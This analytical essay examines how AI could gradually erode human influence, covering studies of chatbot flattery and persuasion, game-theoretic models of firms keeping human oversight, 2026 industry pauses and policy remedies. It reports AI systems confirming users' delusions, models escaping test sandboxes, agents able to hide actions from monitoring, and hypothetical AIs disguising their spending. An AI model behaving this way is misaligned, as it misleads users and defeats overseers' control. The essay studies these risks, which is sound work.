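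Kulveit answered that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but that culture largely creates them, so whoever produced most of the culture would shape demand as well as supply. For example, he claimed that anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate in the United States, and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people running them.

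Davidson thought ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence, so the example didn't show that such ideas would thrive. He also pointed out that people would own the AI systems producing culture. Duvenaud replied that people already produce clickbait for money. Many of the systems would belong to companies competing for attention, and their shareholders might not want to spread any particular idea.

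Davidson's mechanism relies on people imitating those who are flourishing, so it works only if they can recognise who is. They can easily see that someone is ill or broke. But a person whose AI companion has convinced her that politics is pointless may be healthy, rich and content. Her friends may envy her and, if culture also shapes what they count as doing well, copy her. The mechanism therefore protects people's health and wealth better than their political influence.

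Another participant in the discussion doubted that producing most of the culture would be decisive. Even if groups on the side of humans paid for only 1 percent of AI-made content, that content might be nearly as engaging as the rest. The participant compared this with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to its privileges, partly because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could give every side writing as witty as Voltaire's. People would then choose the content whose message they liked best, which is reassuring only if they don't mainly like being flattered.

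### Would companies sell truthful AI?

Truthful AI advisers could warn people when someone is manipulating them, and Davidson relies on such advisers when he argues that leaders would see disempowerment coming. But he also describes how these advisers might disappear even if researchers solve alignment.

As in his scenario with misaligned AI, customers prefer systems that flatter them. Truthful systems also make the companies look bad, for example by describing the harm their products do. Developers stop offering truthful AI on certain topics without admitting it even to themselves, and eventually their own staff have no truthful system to consult. Governments want AI that justifies their plans. A smaller company might offer honest advice, but the big developers could refuse to supply it with models. Even if a few people got truthful AI, others might treat its warnings as attacks.

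Davidson didn't consider this a large threat. AI has to be truthful where customers can check its answers, and he thought this might carry over to other subjects. Employees would have good reasons to want the truth, and companies could keep truthful models for internal use. But a company that kept truthful models for itself and sold flattering ones would have an advantage over its customers.

### What people ask Claude to decide

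*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, provides data on how people respond to flattery and what they let a chatbot decide. Two of its four authors then worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped Kulveit write the gradual disempowerment paper.

The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't really hold that view, or write a public comment in her name that misstates her position.

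By this definition, giving up a skill or deferring to an expert does not necessarily disempower someone. A person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. Empowerment in this sense also differs from influence, because a prisoner can see her situation clearly and act on her values without being able to change much.

The researchers analysed about 1.5 million conversations people had with the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

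A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the ratings mostly measure potential, meaning whether a conversation could have distorted her beliefs, judgements or actions. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |
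| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Although severe cases were rare, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

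In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude enthusiastically agreed with users' existing suspicions more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. Some users suspected, for example, that their family or the intelligence services were persecuting them. Users typically asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, got that confirmation, and then built on the suspicion.

Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, ended a relationship or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some people sent romantic messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, because the conversations don't show mistakes that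 users never realised they had made or never mentioned to Claude.

### Do users like it?

The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose from late 2024 to late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. This is based on more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase.

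The rise began around when Anthropic released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have given people fewer technical failures to complain about, which alone would increase the share of feedback that came from personal conversations.

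Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They gave a thumbs up less often than average when there were signs, often including regret, that Claude had actually distorted their actions or value judgements, so people seem to dislike being misled only once they notice it.

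This supports Davidson's premise that customers like flattery, but it doesn't show that companies will supply more of it. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training to teach the chatbot which ones people prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring one. The share of disempowering answers changed little when there were more answers to pick from. Anthropic's method therefore didn't reward these answers as strongly as raw user ratings might have, but it didn't reliably discourage them.

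The study covers one company's chatbot, and rates may differ for others. It examines conversations one at a time, so it can't show what people did later. The classifiers made mistakes, and some of the summaries they produced didn't match the conversations. The study also doesn't compare its results with life without AI. Friends also take sides in a break-up and draft regrettable messages, but nobody has rated those conversations on a similar scale.

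### AI against champion debaters

Unlike experiments, conversation logs can't prove that a chatbot changed anyone's mind, because its users might have reached the same beliefs without it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, after the researchers subtracted any change among participants who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

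| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win £1,000 for performing best. In coaching, they spent about eight more hours studying their earlier conversations and what the AI would have written in their place. They then made more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance. Across the two experiments with debaters and members of the public, the researchers found no individual who was reliably more persuasive than AI.

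Speed and length seem to explain AI's advantage. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The groups of human and AI persuaders that made more claims changed people's minds more.

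True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that truth will protect people from manipulation. But the researchers checked the claims with an automated system that searched the web, and the saver's representative could do the same for her. The representative could also require a sales agent to keep its messages short.

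In the remaining experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

### How long persuasion lasts, and whether it can help

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the policies again. Among the 2,782 who did, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

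A 14-minute conversation therefore has little lasting effect. But people talk to chatbots more than once, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

The same ability could also improve people's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, because it works by supplying information. They cite research in which AI talked people both out of and into conspiracy theories, and a study in which chatbots increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. In their own experiments, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so. They didn't test whether participants made better decisions afterwards, and people may struggle to absorb 37 claims in 14 minutes.

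### From changed minds to lost influence

The experiments show that AI can change a person's opinions and spending, at least for a while. The Claude study suggests that a small share of users come to believe or do things they might not have otherwise. For people as a whole to lose influence this way, the changes would have to last, reach a large part of the population, and weaken the link between what people would want on reflection and what society does.

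Opposing efforts to persuade people could cancel each other out. If two parties used equally persuasive AI in an election, voters might keep roughly the views they started with. The false beliefs in the Claude conversations also covered many subjects, from police surveillance to the hidden feelings of a romantic interest. Millions of unrelated false beliefs could still make a society worse at governing itself, but neither study measured that.

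Persuasion would be more likely to push everyone the same way if a few companies supplied most of the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if all sides had equal access to the models. That would concentrate power in the developers, as Davidson expects, and humans would still control the persuasion.

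Reaching a whole population may also be harder than persuading volunteers. The participants had agreed to take part, were paid, and were talking to strangers. Outside an experiment, people can end the conversation, and they may trust a friend more than a stranger. But people may not reject messages they know are AI-written, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive.

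Neither study tests Christiano's worry that some values spread more easily than others. The persuaders in the policy experiments argued for a fixed list of proposals, so the results don't show whether the opposite positions would have been harder to persuade people of. Researchers could test this by having the same AI system argue both sides of each question, with equal time and equally accurate claims, and questioning the listeners again a year later. If one side kept winning for reasons its own supporters would reject on reflection, better AI wouldn't help the losing side. The losing side would have to persuade its opponents to accept limits on persuasion.

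## Could people agree to limit delegation?

A firm may want to keep people in charge of its decisions and know that its rival wants the same, yet still fear being the only one to do it. An agreement could remove that fear, but only if each firm expects the other to keep it.

### Two insurers and a repeated choice

Suppose two insurers each decide every year whether to keep human oversight of their AI systems. The table lists invented yearly profits for each insurer, in millions of dollars.

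| | Second insurer keeps oversight | Second insurer drops it |
|---|---|---|
| First insurer keeps oversight | 3 each | First gets 0, second gets 4 |
| First insurer drops it | First gets 4, second gets 0 | 1 each |

If they choose only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by dropping oversight whatever the other does, earning 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps it and 1 instead of 0 if the other drops it. So both drop it and earn 1, although both could have earned 3 by keeping it.

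Now suppose they choose every year without a known end, and each promises to keep oversight until the other drops it, then to drop it forever. An insurer that breaks the agreement gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Let *δ* be the value it puts on a dollar of next year's profit compared with a dollar today. Keeping the agreement pays if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which is true when *δ* is at least one third. At *δ* = 0.5, restraint is worth 6 and breaking the agreement is worth 5. At *δ* = 0.25, restraint is worth 4 and breaking it about 4.33.

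*δ* might be low because owners are impatient, or because an insurer thinks a one-year lead would put its rival out of business and so has little retaliation to fear. Even patient insurers can go on earning 1 indefinitely, because if each expects the other to drop oversight, both will.

The dilemma also depends on the assumption that an insurer earns 4 if it drops oversight while the other keeps it. There is no evidence yet that firms outside high-speed trading lose business by keeping review. If customers punished an insurer for dropping oversight and it earned only 2, neither insurer would have a reason to drop it first.

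### Hidden breaches, more firms and newcomers

The one-third threshold assumes that each insurer sees what the other did last year. If a breach stays hidden for two years, the insurer that breaks the agreement collects the extra profit twice before the other responds, and *δ* has to be at least 0.58. If it stays hidden for four years, *δ* has to be at least 0.76. An insurer can easily drop oversight in secret by keeping its reviewers but giving them too little time to read anything.

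False alarms can also end an agreement. With a 5 percent chance each year that one insurer wrongly accuses the other, an agreement backed by permanent retaliation has only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years. The insurers could retaliate for a year or two and then forgive each other, but a milder punishment deters less.

One impatient firm is enough to start the collapse, and a larger group is more likely to include one. If each firm has an independent 90 percent chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 81 percent with two firms and 35 percent with ten. Retaliation also becomes less targeted, since nine firms that drop oversight to punish the tenth hurt each other and their own customers.

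A newcomer has no record of cooperation to lose, so it can enter without oversight and take customers from the older firms. Those firms then get a payoff of 0 if they keep oversight and 1 if they drop it.

A government can instead change the payoffs by fining insurers that drop oversight. If the fine is more than 1, keeping oversight is the better choice even in a single year, and the fine applies to newcomers as well. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 4. American regulators did something similar when they made every broker check its customers' orders. However, a fine works only on firms the government can enforce it against.

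### Why Davidson thinks leaders could coordinate

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson says the people at the top would very likely be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where stable cooperation is possible. He adds that governments can regulate the companies, and that aligned AI could help the few leaders involved agree on terms.

He also thinks people would have time to act. A coup or a sudden AI takeover might succeed before anyone could respond, but people could watch gradual disempowerment happen and learn how it works. If it threatened everyone, they would all have a reason to stop it. At worst, he suggests, leaders could sit in a bunker during the fiercest competition and then take control of whatever their AI representatives had gained.

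An agreement to limit delegation would do little for most people, as the bunker example shows. A few dozen leaders might agree on limits that protect their own control but don't stop everyone else's influence from shrinking.

### What could prevent an agreement

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that cooperation usually leaves people bargaining over how to divide the gains, with no clearly correct answer. Suppose one country has 1,000 large data centres and another has 400, and both would be safer if there were fewer overall. If each closes half, the first keeps its lead. If both accept a limit of 400, the first gives up 600 and the second gives up nothing. Either deal might be better for both than an unrestricted race, but each country can hold out for the one it prefers. AI advisers could list the possible deals faster than diplomats, but they couldn't show that any one deal was the fair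 one.

Leaders may also care more about the next few years than about what follows. Davidson considers whether people would accept a 1 percentage point higher risk of catastrophe after 20 years in exchange for 5 percent more relative status until then. He doubts many would, because people who expected long and very comfortable lives should become more cautious. But a president with three years left in office, or a chief executive whose board wants results this quarter, may not value the future enough for the agreement to work.

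Verification is harder still. Davidson imagines two countries whose AI systems would each have to confirm that the other will keep its commitments. The first country's system would need to inspect all of the second's training data and code to check that nothing was hidden or faked. The second country refuses, because the inspecting system might pass what it learned to its own government. It would be less worried if it could verify that system first, but the first country refuses that inspection for the same reason. Neither system can be trusted until the other already is, and the countries can't agree to train a joint system either.

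Countries have got around similar problems by checking something simpler. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants without learning how to build the missiles. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips or measure a data centre's electricity use. That would help to enforce a limit on computing power, but it would hardly help with a limit on delegation, because inspectors can't tell from chip counts, electricity use or satellite photographs whether an official read an AI system's recommendation before she signed it.

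Davidson adds that a binding commitment might require countries to hand military power to AI, which they may be afraid to do. They may also refuse a good deal because they think the other side has behaved unforgivably. He compares this to the conflicts between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine. He thinks AI might not help much if the obstacle is pride or ideology.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

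AI companies faced a similar problem in 2026. Like the insurers, each risked falling behind if it held back alone, though most of the companies' promises concerned the speed and safety of AI development, not who makes decisions in ordinary firms.

In February, Anthropic weakened a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier promise applied whatever its rivals did, which in the insurers' game means accepting a payoff of 0 while someone else gets 4.

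*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 people, including OpenAI's chief scientist and other employees of the leading companies, warned that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories said the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace did not yet exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but did not promise to slow down.

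OpenAI then paused twice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, the company halted some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) compared the mood in the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag. Racing drivers obey the flag, which requires them to slow down and not overtake, because officials penalise those who don't. Siegler noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement.

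The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Competitors did not wait, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause, though it had presumably planned the release long before. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

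Both pauses lasted until OpenAI decided it was ready to continue. Outsiders could check only part of its work. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pauses are also weak evidence of restraint, since a company whose agents keep escaping has its own reasons to stop.

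Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic kept smaller research projects going, which would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

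By early December the delay was still in force, and nobody knew whether Anthropic would start in January or extend it. Its rivals had continued to release models. Mowshowitz's Thanksgiving-week newsletter, *AI #196*, mentions OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and discusses Google's Gemini Neon. The rivals must have begun work on these models before the delay, so the launches don't show that they exploited it. Anthropic had also released new models on 9 November.

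Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can see when pretraining begins. But the blogger accepts that there was a delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The blogger also recalls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as one the company would never have to keep. Yet the insurers' agreement also depends on conditional restraint. Anthropic's pledge lacked matching promises from rivals and a way to check that they kept them.

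### From voluntary promises to law

Davidson was right that the leaders could find common ground quickly, but turning it into an obligation was harder. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within nine hours.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. None of these promises limits how fast the companies develop AI or which decisions they hand to it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is voluntary and doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing. Companies that choose their own auditors and tests can all report success without meeting the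 same standard.

A federal task force announced in October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's call.

Amodei thinks companies can improve each other's behaviour without a law, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the insurers' game, this works if good staff and loyal customers are worth more to an insurer than the 1 it gains by dropping oversight. Amodei gives no figures, and he accepts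 that competition also drives companies to behave worse.

He also wants legislation. One of his proposals would limit delegation directly by making companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, so that people have time to study it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, with an exception for safety and security research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

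OpenAI asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. It proposed tracking progress partly by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and published its own scores as a first step. A shared measure would make it harder for companies to race ahead in secret, at least if outsiders could confirm the scores. But perplexity measures what a model can do, not how much its owner lets it decide, so it wouldn't show whether an insurer had stopped checking its claims.

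David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but small ones can't. Rules strict enough to stop a newcomer from undercutting careful firms may also stop it from competing at all. Exempting small companies would help them, but safety advocates say small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

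A national law also wouldn't bind foreign rivals. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The United States and China have set up a channel for reporting incidents, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Neither step yet limits what anyone may delegate to AI.

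### Remedies for different failures

A slower pace would give people time but would not by itself keep them represented. The remedies below address different ways people could lose influence.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost to competitiveness | If one country declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required human decisions | Firms drop oversight because their rivals do | Low for rare decisions, high for fast and frequent ones | Its exporters can undercut firms that bear the cost |
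| Duty of loyalty for personal agents | An agent serves its provider instead of its user | Low, though providers lose commissions | Other countries can still demand loyalty from agents sold to their residents |
| Publicly guaranteed AI representatives | People who can't pay have a weak agent or none | The taxes that pay for them | Its own poorer citizens lose most |
| Assembly of citizens' agents | Separate agents fail to act together, and the rich have stronger ones | Low for the assembly, very high if the state bans private agents | People and firms using its private agents can pull ahead |
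| Limits on AI-owned property | Wealth builds up that no person directs | Low if AI may still manage what people own | It can become a haven for companies without human owners |

In 2026, California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Such a rule costs little because firing is rare. If an employer with 10,000 workers dismisses 300 a year, and a manager paid $50 an hour spends four hours on each case, the reviews cost $60,000 a year, or $6 per worker. By contrast, the insurer that reviewed every claim paid about 34 times as much per hour as the one that reviewed none. The employer can also comply in form only, by giving the manager one afternoon to review all 300 cases. Regulators could ask how long she spent on each case and how often she overruled the system, though rare overruling might only mean that the system was usually right.

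The European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach. It requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These duties also cover foreign companies that sell such systems in the EU, so a country could not exempt its exporters by declining to pass a similar law. But the EU has postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Even governments that have agreed on human oversight may hesitate to impose its costs.

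A duty of loyalty would help the saver whose system steers her into funds that pay her provider a commission. American law has long required the people who run private workplace pension plans to act solely in the members' interest, and legislators could apply the same standard to AI agents. Providers might then charge for agents they now give away, because they could no longer earn money by steering users. Disloyalty would be difficult to prove, since people seldom notice that their agent got them a slightly worse price, but a regulator could give an agent thousands of test purchases and check whether it favoured its provider's partners. The duty would not prevent a loyal agent from losing to a stronger one.

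Publicly guaranteed representatives would narrow that gap. At $100 a year for each of about 270 million American adults, they would cost about $27 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of the country's output. But as Kulveit points out, anyone who could pay for more computing power would still have a stronger system. The government might also be tempted to influence the representatives it paid for, which would be especially dangerous when a citizen was in a dispute with it. The government could instead give people vouchers for a provider of their choice and make the provider owe its duty of loyalty to them.

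One reader of Kulveit's post went further and proposed that the government assign each citizen an equally powerful AI, customised to that person's values. These AIs would debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. Otherwise, the reader argued, rich people would buy more and smarter agents, reckless people would supervise theirs less, and those who started out powerful and took the most risks would pull ahead. A smaller parliament might be enough, because a random sample of 1,000 agents would usually reflect the population's split on a yes-or-no question to within about three percentage points.

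The assembly could pass laws, but private AI systems would still compete outside it. The reader therefore thought the plan would work only if the government, or a coalition of AI systems with good values, banned that competition. This remedy is the most vulnerable to another country refusing to take part, because a country with a complete ban would lose most of the economic and military benefits of private AI while the other country kept them. The ban would also give whoever ran the official system enormous power.

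Limiting AI-owned property would require much less of people. Davidson's rule that a human should ultimately own any company run by AI need not make the company less competitive, but it would be hard to enforce because a company could name an owner who never gets any money. Another participant in the discussion of Davidson's post suggested that AI systems could also make it hard to tell a company's expenses from their own consumption. For example, a system might buy computing power for its own project and record the purchase as research.

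A country that declined to limit AI-owned property could register ownerless companies for a fee, as some countries already register foreign ships under lax rules. Ports elsewhere still inspect those ships, and other countries could similarly refuse to let ownerless companies buy land, hold bank accounts or sue in their courts. This would work less well against a company that needed only computers and customers in the country where it was registered.
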